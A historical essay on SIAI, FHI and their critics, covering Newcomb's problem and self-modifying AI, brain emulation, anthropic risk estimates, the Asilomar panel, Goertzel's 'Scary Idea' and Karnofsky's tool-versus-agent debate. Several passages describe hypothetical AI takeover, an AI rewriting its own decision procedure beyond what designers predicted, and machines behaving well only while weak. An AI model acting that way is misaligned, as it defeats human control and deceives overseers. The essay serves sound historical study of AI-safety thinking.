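### Two boxes and a self-modifying machine

SIAI's work on decision theory looks even further from mainstream AI. Much of it began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being extremely good at predicting people offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and Box B is opaque. You may take only B or both boxes. The being has already put $1 million in B if it predicted you would take only B, and has left B empty if it predicted you would take both. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*,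 a post on *Overcoming Bias*, the being has been right 100 times out of 100.

| Your choice | It predicted that you would take only B | It predicted that you would take both |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Your choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, and taking both gives you $1,000 more whatever they contain, so the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. People who take only B almost always leave with a million dollars, so this theory recommends taking only B. On this view, the predictor does not need to be nearly perfect. If it is right with probability *q*, taking only B yields $1,000,000 × *q* on average, and taking both yields $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*). Taking only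 B is better whenever *q* is above 0.5005.

Evidential theory seems to give the wrong answer in a different case. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagined a gene that makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although gum protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers; among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Everyone should therefore chew gum, but deciding to chew suggests that you have the gene, so evidential theory seems to recommend against it.

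The dispute mattered to SIAI because a machine might be able to change how it makes decisions. Suppose an AI follows causal decision theory and learns that the predictor will examine it tomorrow. Its theory recommends that it rewrite itself today so that it is certain to take only B, because this will cause the predictor to put the million in the box. The AI would then follow a different theory, and designers could no longer rely on what they had worked out about the original AI's behaviour. LessWrong's *Reflective Decision Theory* explicitly connects this problem to Friendly AI, on the grounds that an AI needs a decision theory it has no reason to replace if it is to preserve friendly values as it modifies itself.

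Under Yudkowsky's own theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, wherever else that computation may happen. A predictor that works out your decision is in effect performing the same computation, so you should take only B. The gene performs no such computation, so you should chew the gum. Under the theory, two identical programs should also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. This is more realistic for software than for people, since one program can sometimes read another's code. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on *LessWrong*, accordingly asks readers to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code.

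The argument from self-modification has two limits. An AI that changes its way of deciding could keep all its goals, so an unstable decision theory does not necessarily mean unstable values. An AI using causal decision theory also would not turn into exactly the agent that Yudkowsky wanted. If the predictor examined it yesterday, rewriting itself today cannot affect the prediction, so it has no reason to change how it decides in that case. But the basic objection still has force. In *Understanding Trust*, a later technical work, Demski treats it as a kind of inconsistency for a decision theory to recommend switching to another, and notes that causal decision theory has this problem in Newcomb's problem.

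Yudkowsky was slow to publish his timeless decision theory. When a reader asked why he had not explained its central idea earlier, he said he had been saving it for a doctoral thesis or another publication, and had also used the problem to test would-be AI researchers. He posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, on *LessWrong* before the institute published the full paper in 2010.

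### How to copy a brain

FHI's 2007 workshop led to its most technical project of the decade, a plan for copying a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) describes how people might create a mind in software without understanding how minds work. This would involve cutting a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, scanning them with microscopes, turning the images into a model of all the cells and their connections, and running the model on a computer.

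The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much biological detail matters. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from interacting brain modules down to quantum effects. For several of these levels, it estimates how many operations per second a real-time emulation would need and the year when a $1 million computer might provide them.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Estimated year |
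|---|---|---|
| Simplified populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Networks of individual firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| The same, with the chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| The same, with proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most workshop participants thought that the answer lay somewhere between individual firing neurons and metabolism. Estimates within that range still differ by a factor of ten million in computing power and by 25 years in date. The dates also assume that hardware would keep getting cheaper at the same rate as before. The first supercomputer officially measured at 10¹⁸ operations a second appeared in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

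Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) is closer to ordinary science than *Creating Friendly AI* is. It splits the project into problems that microscope engineers and neuroscientists were already working on. Experiments could show how much detail an emulation needs, and small brains could serve as test cases, though in 2008 nobody had convincingly emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

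### Disasters that leave no witnesses

FHI also studied how to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. People normally estimate the risk of disasters from how often they have happened, but nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everybody. Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

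Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe has probability *P* of striking during some period, and that if it strikes, humans still exist afterwards with probability *Q*. The chance that surviving humans will find such a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, this comes to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Survivors who took the historical record at face value would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. The error grows as *Q* shrinks, so the record is least informative about the worst disasters. The Moon's craters offer a possible check for asteroids, because they form whether or not anyone survives on Earth.

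The reasoning is controversial. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since argued that the anthropic shadow does not bias risk estimates as claimed. Much depends on whether people should take their own existence for granted. If they treat their survival as evidence, a long history without extinction is a good reason to think the risk was low, and much of the supposed bias disappears.

In 2005, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a way around part of the problem. If disasters that sterilise whole planets were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster could strike. Because Earth formed rather late, they calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. The result covers natural events and accidents in physics experiments that nature could also cause, so it offers no reassurance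 about a technology that has never existed before.

Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand examined how reliable risk calculations are. Suppose physicists argue that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is mistaken, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a one-in-a-million risk, a thousand times the stated risk. For very small probabilities, then, the chance that the experts have made an error can matter more than the number they calculate. The same reasoning applies to claims that the risk from AI is negligible.

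### Methods and publication

The main differences between the institutes and the mainstream are easiest to see side by side.

| | Mainstream AI research | SIAI | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Programs for defined tasks | Goals and decisions of a future self-improving AI | Threats to humanity's future and technologies that might transform it |
| Method | Algorithms, data and experiments | Thought experiments, informal designs and decision theory | Philosophical argument, probability models and technical forecasts |
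| Measure of success | Scores on shared tests | No agreed measure | Academic publication and influence on other researchers |
| Place of publication | Peer-reviewed conferences and journals | Mostly its own website, blogs and edited books | Journals, academic books and its own reports |
| Training of staff | Usually doctorates in computer science, statistics or engineering | Mixed; Yudkowsky was self-taught | Mostly doctorates in philosophy or the sciences |
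| Attitude to building systems | Build now and improve the result | Yudkowsky wanted the theory first, while Goertzel's group wrote code | No plans to build an AI |

SIAI itself published its major technical works of the period, *Creating Friendly AI*, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* and *Timeless Decision Theory*, without academic peer review. Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* and his *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* appeared in academic books, and from 2009 Shulman, Salamon and others presented papers at philosophy conferences. The total amount of peer-reviewed work up to 2010 was small by any reasonable count, though the exact number depends on whether it includes such books and conferences, where reviewing varies a great deal.

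FHI published much more, but rarely where AI researchers would read it. Sandberg recalls that its members later began attending and publishing at AI conferences, partly because practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety.

### AGI builders and machine ethicists

The AGI builders wanted to create general intelligence, as SIAI did, but did not share its view of the danger. They expected to learn how to build it by writing programs. They discussed complete designs for minds at Goertzel's 2006 workshop and at AGI-08, their first full conference, hosted by the University of Memphis. Goertzel's Novamente, for example, followed much the same plan as his later OpenCog, while Pei Wang's NARS was a reasoning system designed to cope with too little knowledge and time.

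Unlike SIAI's Friendly AI theorists, the AGI builders had running code, but they lacked the clear tests used in mainstream AI. A system designed to eventually become generally intelligent may at first do worse than a program built for a single task, so a poor score does not refute the design. This made it hard to tell slow progress from no progress. Some builders took safety seriously, but apart from talks such as Omohundro's, the AGI-08 conference was mostly about how to make such systems work.

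The machine ethicists started from computers that already existed or soon would. In *Moral Machines* (2009), the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen asked how engineers could make robots and software sensitive to moral considerations. They compared a top-down approach, which gives a machine ethical principles to apply, with a bottom-up approach, in which it learns acceptable behaviour from experience. They thought engineers would probably need to combine the two. They also thought a machine could need some moral sensitivity without being a full moral agent. A program that makes decisions about hospital patients, for example, can do harm without having general intelligence.

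Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built such a program. Their MedEthEx dealt with one dilemma in medical ethics: whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program described each case by how far the options respected the patient's autonomy, prevented harm and did good. From a few cases on which ethicists agreed, it learned a rule for weighing these duties against one another, which it could apply to new cases. The Andersons could check its answers against the judgement of ethicists, so they had a way to measure success that SIAI lacked.

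Yudkowsky's objection to short lists of principles would apply to MedEthEx if someone gave its three duties to a superintelligence. The objection is much weaker for a program that advises a nurse, because the nurse can ignore bad advice and the programmers can correct the rule the next day.

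## How did AI researchers and critics respond at the time?

Most AI researchers never responded to SIAI in print. They may have disagreed, never heard of the institute, or seen nothing to gain from discussing human-level AI in public. Other people made fun of the subject, and in June 2010 GiveWell called it a shame that so many laughed it off. A smaller number of critics gave reasons for their objections. Several of them had spent years arguing with SIAI or working alongside it, and they accepted more of its case than the people who laughed did.

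### Hibbard's political objection

Hibbard, whose plan for machines that love people became Yudkowsky's favourite cautionary example, also criticised SIAI's plans. His main complaint in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, May 2003) was that the institute ignored politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable. It relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

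Hibbard thought wealthy organisations, rather than these researchers, would decide the goals of the strongest AIs. The researchers' ideas might start on a $5,000 desktop computer, but the strongest AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" that those organisations owned. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. He believed only a broad public movement, acting through elected governments and an agency that monitored AI development, could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests.

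Yudkowsky replied for SIAI the next day. He thought that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that a team that knew how to give an AI any values it liked would also know how to give it values that represented all of humanity, while a team without this knowledge would lose control of its AI whatever values it intended. He therefore described people who competed to choose the AI's values as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

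But a team that knows how to represent humanity may not want to. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered this skill would use it for something "so small and mean". He was guessing about the character of people who did not yet exist, and Hibbard had already warned against trusting the good intentions of individuals.

Hibbard also objected that SIAI's guidelines left their most important terms undefined. The guidelines required the AI to follow its programmers' intentions and correct mistaken goals, but a company could define "intentions" and "mistaken" to suit itself. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete and that this was alarming. He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI and the computations it could perform. He did not think guidelines could ever force Friendliness on anyone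 who opposed it, since he would be astonished if he could get even willing people to understand the method.

Yudkowsky traced the dispute to different expectations of how AI would develop. He thought Hibbard's politics made sense only if everyone's AIs improved at roughly the same rate and became powerful a little at a time, whereas he worried about an AI that suddenly went "FOOM". Hibbard denied assuming this. He compared AI to nuclear power, where government workers inspect complicated designs for safety and American voters' doubts had stopped new plants. Goertzel joined in two weeks later and, in a message that Hibbard quoted, said the main division was between people who expected a radical insight to cause a sudden takeoff and people who expected to approach true AI gradually.

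Goertzel's diagnosis explains much of the dispute, because voters and regulators can do little about an intelligence explosion that lasts a week. But a government could regulate who may start one.

Yudkowsky then asked for one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds, which he said no supporter of regulation had yet been able to name. Hibbard answered that his case rested on the danger of having no regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate. He did write a draft regulation at SIAI's request. On 10 May 2006, three days before the first Singularity Summit, he sent a further question to an address at Stanford. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether SIAI meant to build AI before anybody else and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how it would enforce its design without governments.

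It was a good question, because an institute that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything that followed, and saw no value in regulation, had to either build it first or persuade whoever did. Hibbard was also right about ownership, since a few wealthy companies now run the most capable AI systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

### The rapture of the geeks

*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers, devoted its June 2008 issue to the Singularity. The editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, mostly ridiculed the idea, calling it "the rapture of the geeks" and remarking that its believers always predict the great advances will come soon enough to save them from death.

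This was aimed at Kurzweil and the hope of living forever as software, not at SIAI's warnings. People often confused the two. The science journalist John Horgan, who wrote about the brain for the issue, interviewed Yudkowsky online the same year. He later admitted, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that the interview had gone badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

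The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the most detailed argument in the issue in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He doubted that technology was speeding up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the inventions of his own lifetime had mattered much less. He also objected to extending one growth curve into unrelated fields. People had used brain signals to send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts expected such links to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this ignored how hard a person has to concentrate to send each bit, and how little anyone knew about which brain processes correspond to which thoughts.

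Nordmann was right that a trend needs a cause to keep it going, but his example has aged badly. By 2023, implants could turn the attempted speech of paralysed people into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation. A reader who commented under the article in 2009 made the more basic objection that accelerating technology is only supporting evidence for a Singularity, and that the real question is whether anybody can produce a self-improving AI. Nordmann's article hardly discusses that question.

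Rodney Brooks, a robotics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the keynote speaker at SIAI's 2007 Summit, fully expected machines to become intelligent and even conscious. Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, rejected the idea of a sudden "big bang" and thought machines would improve gradually, generation by generation. An AGI would need to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years or a hundred. He believed machines would not take over, because people would put the same technology into their own heads and always stay a step ahead.

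Brooks's reassurance works only if implants improve as fast as computers. If Nordmann was right that people understood very little about the link between brain and machine, Brooks had much less reason to be calm.

In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), Jeff Hawkins, who had founded a company that modelled computer memory on the human brain, argued that an intelligence explosion would never happen. He thought intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a better design alone would not make a machine much more intelligent. He added that exponential growth consumes exponentially more matter, energy and time, which are always limited. His point about training is a serious objection to an overnight takeoff, although machines, unlike people, could copy what another has learned. His point about limits is weaker, because growth could continue far beyond human ability before reaching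 one.

Other contributors were sceptical without giving much of an argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw not the slightest reason to believe in a Singularity, and compared it to the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood, which never arrived. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, was also sceptical but did not know why. Hofstadter doubted a Singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, though he thought the consequences would be enormous.

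Vinge replied last and stood by his date of 2030, provided that no catastrophe came first. He agreed with Nordmann that forecasting from trends invites embarrassment. He also conceded that his prediction might fail if, as Brooks suspected, the brain does something other than computing.

### The panel at Asilomar

The closest thing to an official view came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They included Sebastian Thrun, whose car had won the desert race, the machine learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, and the cognitive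 scientist Margaret Boden. Nobody from SIAI or FHI is on the list.

The participants split into three groups, covering long-term concerns, short-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of emails and telephone calls, they met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the comparison between the two meetings should not go too far. The biologists had suddenly gained the power to alter genes and had just paused their research, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

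This interim report described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity, and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The long-term group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and redirecting attention to problems people could act on sooner.

Even so, some panel members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of it, so that they could judge the likelihood and risk of each. Members also shared the view that more research would be valuable on checking in advance everything a complex system might do. Much of this overlaps with what SIAI wanted, although the panel thought disaster far less likely than SIAI did.

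The other two groups made suggestions about nearer problems:

- using AI to protect people's privacy
- building machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and that can hand control back to a person smoothly
- preparing for malicious software that learns a great deal about its victims over a long time and then acts in secret, although the chairs knew of no such attack so far
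- working out who is liable when a machine that acts on its own does something costly and unforeseen
- studying how people respond to machines that display feelings they do not have

The report's weakness is that it gives conclusions without reasons. The long-term group wanted to share the "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but the chairs did not set out that rationale. Members of the SIAI community who came across the report complained that they could find nothing to justify it. The chairs did mention the slow pace of progress, and some researchers relied on the same kind of evidence. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) wrote that he was "not remotely worried", as someone who had toiled for many months on his own AI algorithm.

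Yudkowsky meant his story of the nuclear pile as an answer to this reasoning. People who build AI systems are excellent judges of what those systems can do now and will probably do in the next few years, but they are less reliable about what would happen once machines could do AI research themselves, because nobody had seen that. The panel also gave no dates or probabilities, so it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong.

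The panel presented its findings to colleagues in an hour-long session at IJCAI (2009), a leading AI conference, in Pasadena that July. Three years later, a book on the Singularity reprinted the panel's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). In a comment printed with the report, one reader replied that the Singularity is not like climate change, because people would work on it "mostly for happy reasons".

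Some of the panel's confidence later faded. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which had come from outside AI, had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the long-running project of that name, which studies the effects of AI, back to his panel.

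### Friendly AI in the textbook

In the same year as the panel, students of AI could read about SIAI's ideas in the field's standard textbook, the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig of Google. A section on ethics and risks in its last part lists harms including lost jobs and lost privacy, and ends with the possibility that success in AI could mean the end of the human race.

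Russell and Norvig gave three ways this might happen. The AI might misjudge the state of the world, have the wrong goal, or change as it learned until it behaved as nobody had intended. Their example of a wrong goal was a machine told to minimise human suffering. The machine might conclude that it should kill everyone, since people will always find some way to suffer, whereas a human would never take the instruction so literally.

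Russell and Norvig then summarised Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which he argued that designers should build in friendliness from the start but expect their designs to have flaws and the machine to change over time. They restated this as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that still work when participants pursue their own goals. They wrote that a fixed goal would not be enough, because people's moral views change over time. But a machine free to revise its morals might notice that people kill insects because insects have primitive brains, and conclude that it could kill humans for the same reason. They also mentioned Omohundro's chess program and said that even such a modest system needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

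The passage is a small part of a book of over a thousand pages, and its authors were cautious about the Singularity. They pointed out that every technology so far has levelled off after a period of exponential growth. They treated Friendly AI as a real engineering problem without accepting SIAI's forecast. This is strong evidence against the view that the whole field ridiculed SIAI, though it shows only what two prominent researchers thought.

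### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI and had been SIAI's director of research, objected in an October 2010 blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". He wrote it because people influenced by SIAI had swamped an earlier post about OpenCog with comments. They hoped his project would fail so that it would not kill everybody. One of them compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

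He accepted that AGI was an existential risk that could wipe out humanity. The "Scary Idea" he rejected was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of safety is *highly likely* to cause human extinction. He had found no clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together himself from four claims he had heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
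2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a sudden takeoff is fairly likely and humans could hardly stop it.
4. Such a takeoff would probably end badly unless it began with a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel thought the first claim reasonably plausible, although he wondered if great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other minds. He doubted the second, because human values have changed constantly throughout history and survived in many forms. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected gradual progress until then. He had no strong opinion about how such a takeoff would turn out.

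Goertzel objected that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. He gave no figures, but, as an illustration, someone who puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at 50 per cent, and the chance that such a takeoff would end in disaster also at 50 per cent, gets an overall risk of 25 per cent. That is far below "highly likely", but it equals the lowest figure Bostrom had considered reasonable for all existential risks together, so rejecting the Scary Idea is not a reason to stop worrying.

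Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof holds only under assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and about what "safe" means, which nobody could state precisely. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He expected any practical AGI to be somewhat unpredictable.

He proposed to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to go on, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He anticipated the objection that an early AGI might rapidly become far more capable before anybody had finished studying it, but he thought this unlikely. An artificial toddler's good behaviour may also reveal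 little about what a far more capable system would do. Yudkowsky made this point about machines that please people only while they are weak.

Goertzel thought that stopping work on advanced AGI would also kill people, because many people die every day and AGI could cure diseases and protect humanity from other technologies. Bostrom had answered this argument in *Astronomical Waste*, but only for readers who care about future generations as much as about people alive now.

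Goertzel claimed that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil also rejected the Scary Idea. This was fair to Hanson and Kurzweil, but SIAI's supporters questioned whether it was true of Bostrom. A chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book argues that doom may well be the default outcome. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) returned to the argument and began with a list of points on which Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed, including that humanity is on a risky course.

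### Tools and agents

The most thorough criticism came from outside AI. GiveWell had said in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but that SIAI was not a strong choice for donors. In May 2012, after donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate SIAI, its co-executive director Holden Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on *LessWrong*. He argued that the institute's approach, if it had any effect on the risk of extinction, would increase it (Karnofsky, 2012).

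He asked readers to suppose that SIAI had built a superintelligence with a goal it believed to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if somebody switched it on. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure, but he compared the plan to cryptography, where researchers prove that a system is secure and then discover that the proof was mistaken or that they had defined "secure" wrongly. Cryptographers have had decades to learn from such failures, but SIAI's plan had to work the first time.

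Karnofsky thought there was a safer way. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can follow it, ignore it or ask for another. He called this a tool. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity | Calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity |
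| Step 2 | Show a person the result and the reasons for it | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky argued that a tool does not want anything, so it has no reason to deceive its user. Nearly all existing software could run this way, and he expected that AGI could too. A tool AGI might even help people work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that SIAI had simply assumed AGI would be an agent, and that Omohundro had written the same assumption into his definition of AI.

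Yudkowsky had discussed something similar in 2008. He argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn and find good answers among countless bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it did not address the example of ordinary software.

In June 2012 Yudkowsky wrote a longer reply. He said the idea was much less obvious than Karnofsky supposed, since earlier writers on the dangers of AI had not proposed it. He also thought the comparison with Google Maps was misleading. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but a superintelligence's plan might have millions of consequences, and the machine would have to choose which to show. Choosing well would require knowing what people care about, which is a large part of the problem of Friendliness. He said proofs were meant to stop small errors from accumulating as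 an AI rewrote itself many times, and that they did not guarantee a good outcome.

Yudkowsky's point about hidden consequences is strong, but it shows that a tool can be dangerous, not that it is as dangerous as an agent. A person who receives a bad plan still has a chance to notice the problem. His answer about proofs also doesn't refute most of Karnofsky's comparison with cryptography, because a system can be proven to keep its goal perfectly even if that goal is badly defined.

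Readers of Karnofsky's post also argued about the distinction between tools and agents. One wrote that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Another replied that, even if this were true, the tool would have to be so advanced that nobody could build one by accident, but then acknowledged that evolution had done roughly that with humans.

Karnofsky had also considered the reply that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that people that reckless would not bother with Friendliness theory either, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. Events since then support the prediction that people would build agents anyway. Companies first offered language models mainly to answer questions, and within a few years they were competing to sell versions that act for their users.

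His last objection was that SIAI's scenario required too many specific things to happen. More limited AI might change the world so much that earlier theory became useless. Because programmers judge the intelligence of something like Apple's Siri by how much it helps people, they might also find that they could not make a system intelligent without making it helpful. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

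### The institute's record

Karnofsky also doubted that SIAI was the right organisation for the job, even for people who accepted its mission. With so much supposedly at stake, he expected impressive people to endorse its arguments. SIAI's supporters pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had heard both speak at the Summits and thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

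In 2011, Tallinn had offered him a different endorsement by quoting Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This is one engineer's remark, reported by a major donor, but it shows that SIAI had some admirers in industry.

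Karnofsky was most critical of SIAI's belief in its own rationality. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but he compared them to an essay about what makes a good basketball player, which does not show that its writer can play. He wanted to see objective achievements, such as a successful business or a prestigious award. SIAI seemed to take disagreement as a sign that other people were less rational. Its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and published little research. He also saw the 2009 theft as a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

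He recommended that donors worried about existential risk put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation. Some supporters had told him that SIAI deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, agreed with some of the complaints, especially those about the institute's past competence. He considered the others, including the tool argument, mistaken, but admitted that SIAI had never answered them clearly in writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky had already noticed some of them, including the strategic plan and monthly progress reports, and counted Muehlhauser's candour in SIAI's favour.

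Four years later, Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once thought he disagreed with the institute's supporters mainly about how to treat tiny probabilities. He had since come to think that no established field, including AI research, had the expertise to say how serious the risk was, so he considered AI researchers' lack of concern weaker evidence than he had before. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation that had made the risks of advanced AI a priority. It began to fund MIRI despite strong reservations about MIRI's research.

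## What did the community lead to, and how do scholars explain it?

Karnofsky's move from critic to funder came relatively late. By 2016 the community's members had already helped to start an AI company and several research institutes, and had alarmed some of OpenAI's founders. The evidence for these links varies. A link is direct if money, staff or a personal introduction came from the community, partial if the community was one influence among several, and only claimed if the sole evidence is someone's word.

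### Legg, Thiel and DeepMind

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had known people in these circles for a decade. He worked for Goertzel's software company around 2000 and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him. In 2008 SIAI's Canadian branch gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his research. The following year he spoke to about fifty people at a transhumanist meeting in London. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the talk ended with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

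Legg took SIAI's worry seriously but thought its strategy would almost certainly fail. On his blog in 2009, he described the institute as betting on a single coordinated project to build a provably correct machine. He wanted something like a venture capital firm that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Ideas about safety would develop in the background until one team got close to AGI, and then everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. DeepMind was a single company rather than a fund, but it followed Legg's order of work more closely than Yudkowsky's.

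Legg still feared AI after he had a company to run. In a 2011 interview with *LessWrong*, which NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls revealing, he ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

The community also helped DeepMind find its first large investor. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis. According to *Book Review*, an essay about the book on the blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider, relaying a *New York Times* report, places the meeting with Thiel at a party in his house. Hassabis had prepared for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Thiel invited the three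 founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. The database LittleSis records only that Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference.

The details differ, but in each of these versions the Summit brought the two sides together, so this link is direct. Much of the detail probably comes from Hassabis, since Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

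It is less clear that Thiel invested because he was worried about AI. Another review of the biography, *Book review* on *LessWrong*, reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anybody else believed in it, and that by late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Tallinn played a smaller part than people often suppose. In a comment headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he called that claim "moderately misleading" because his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

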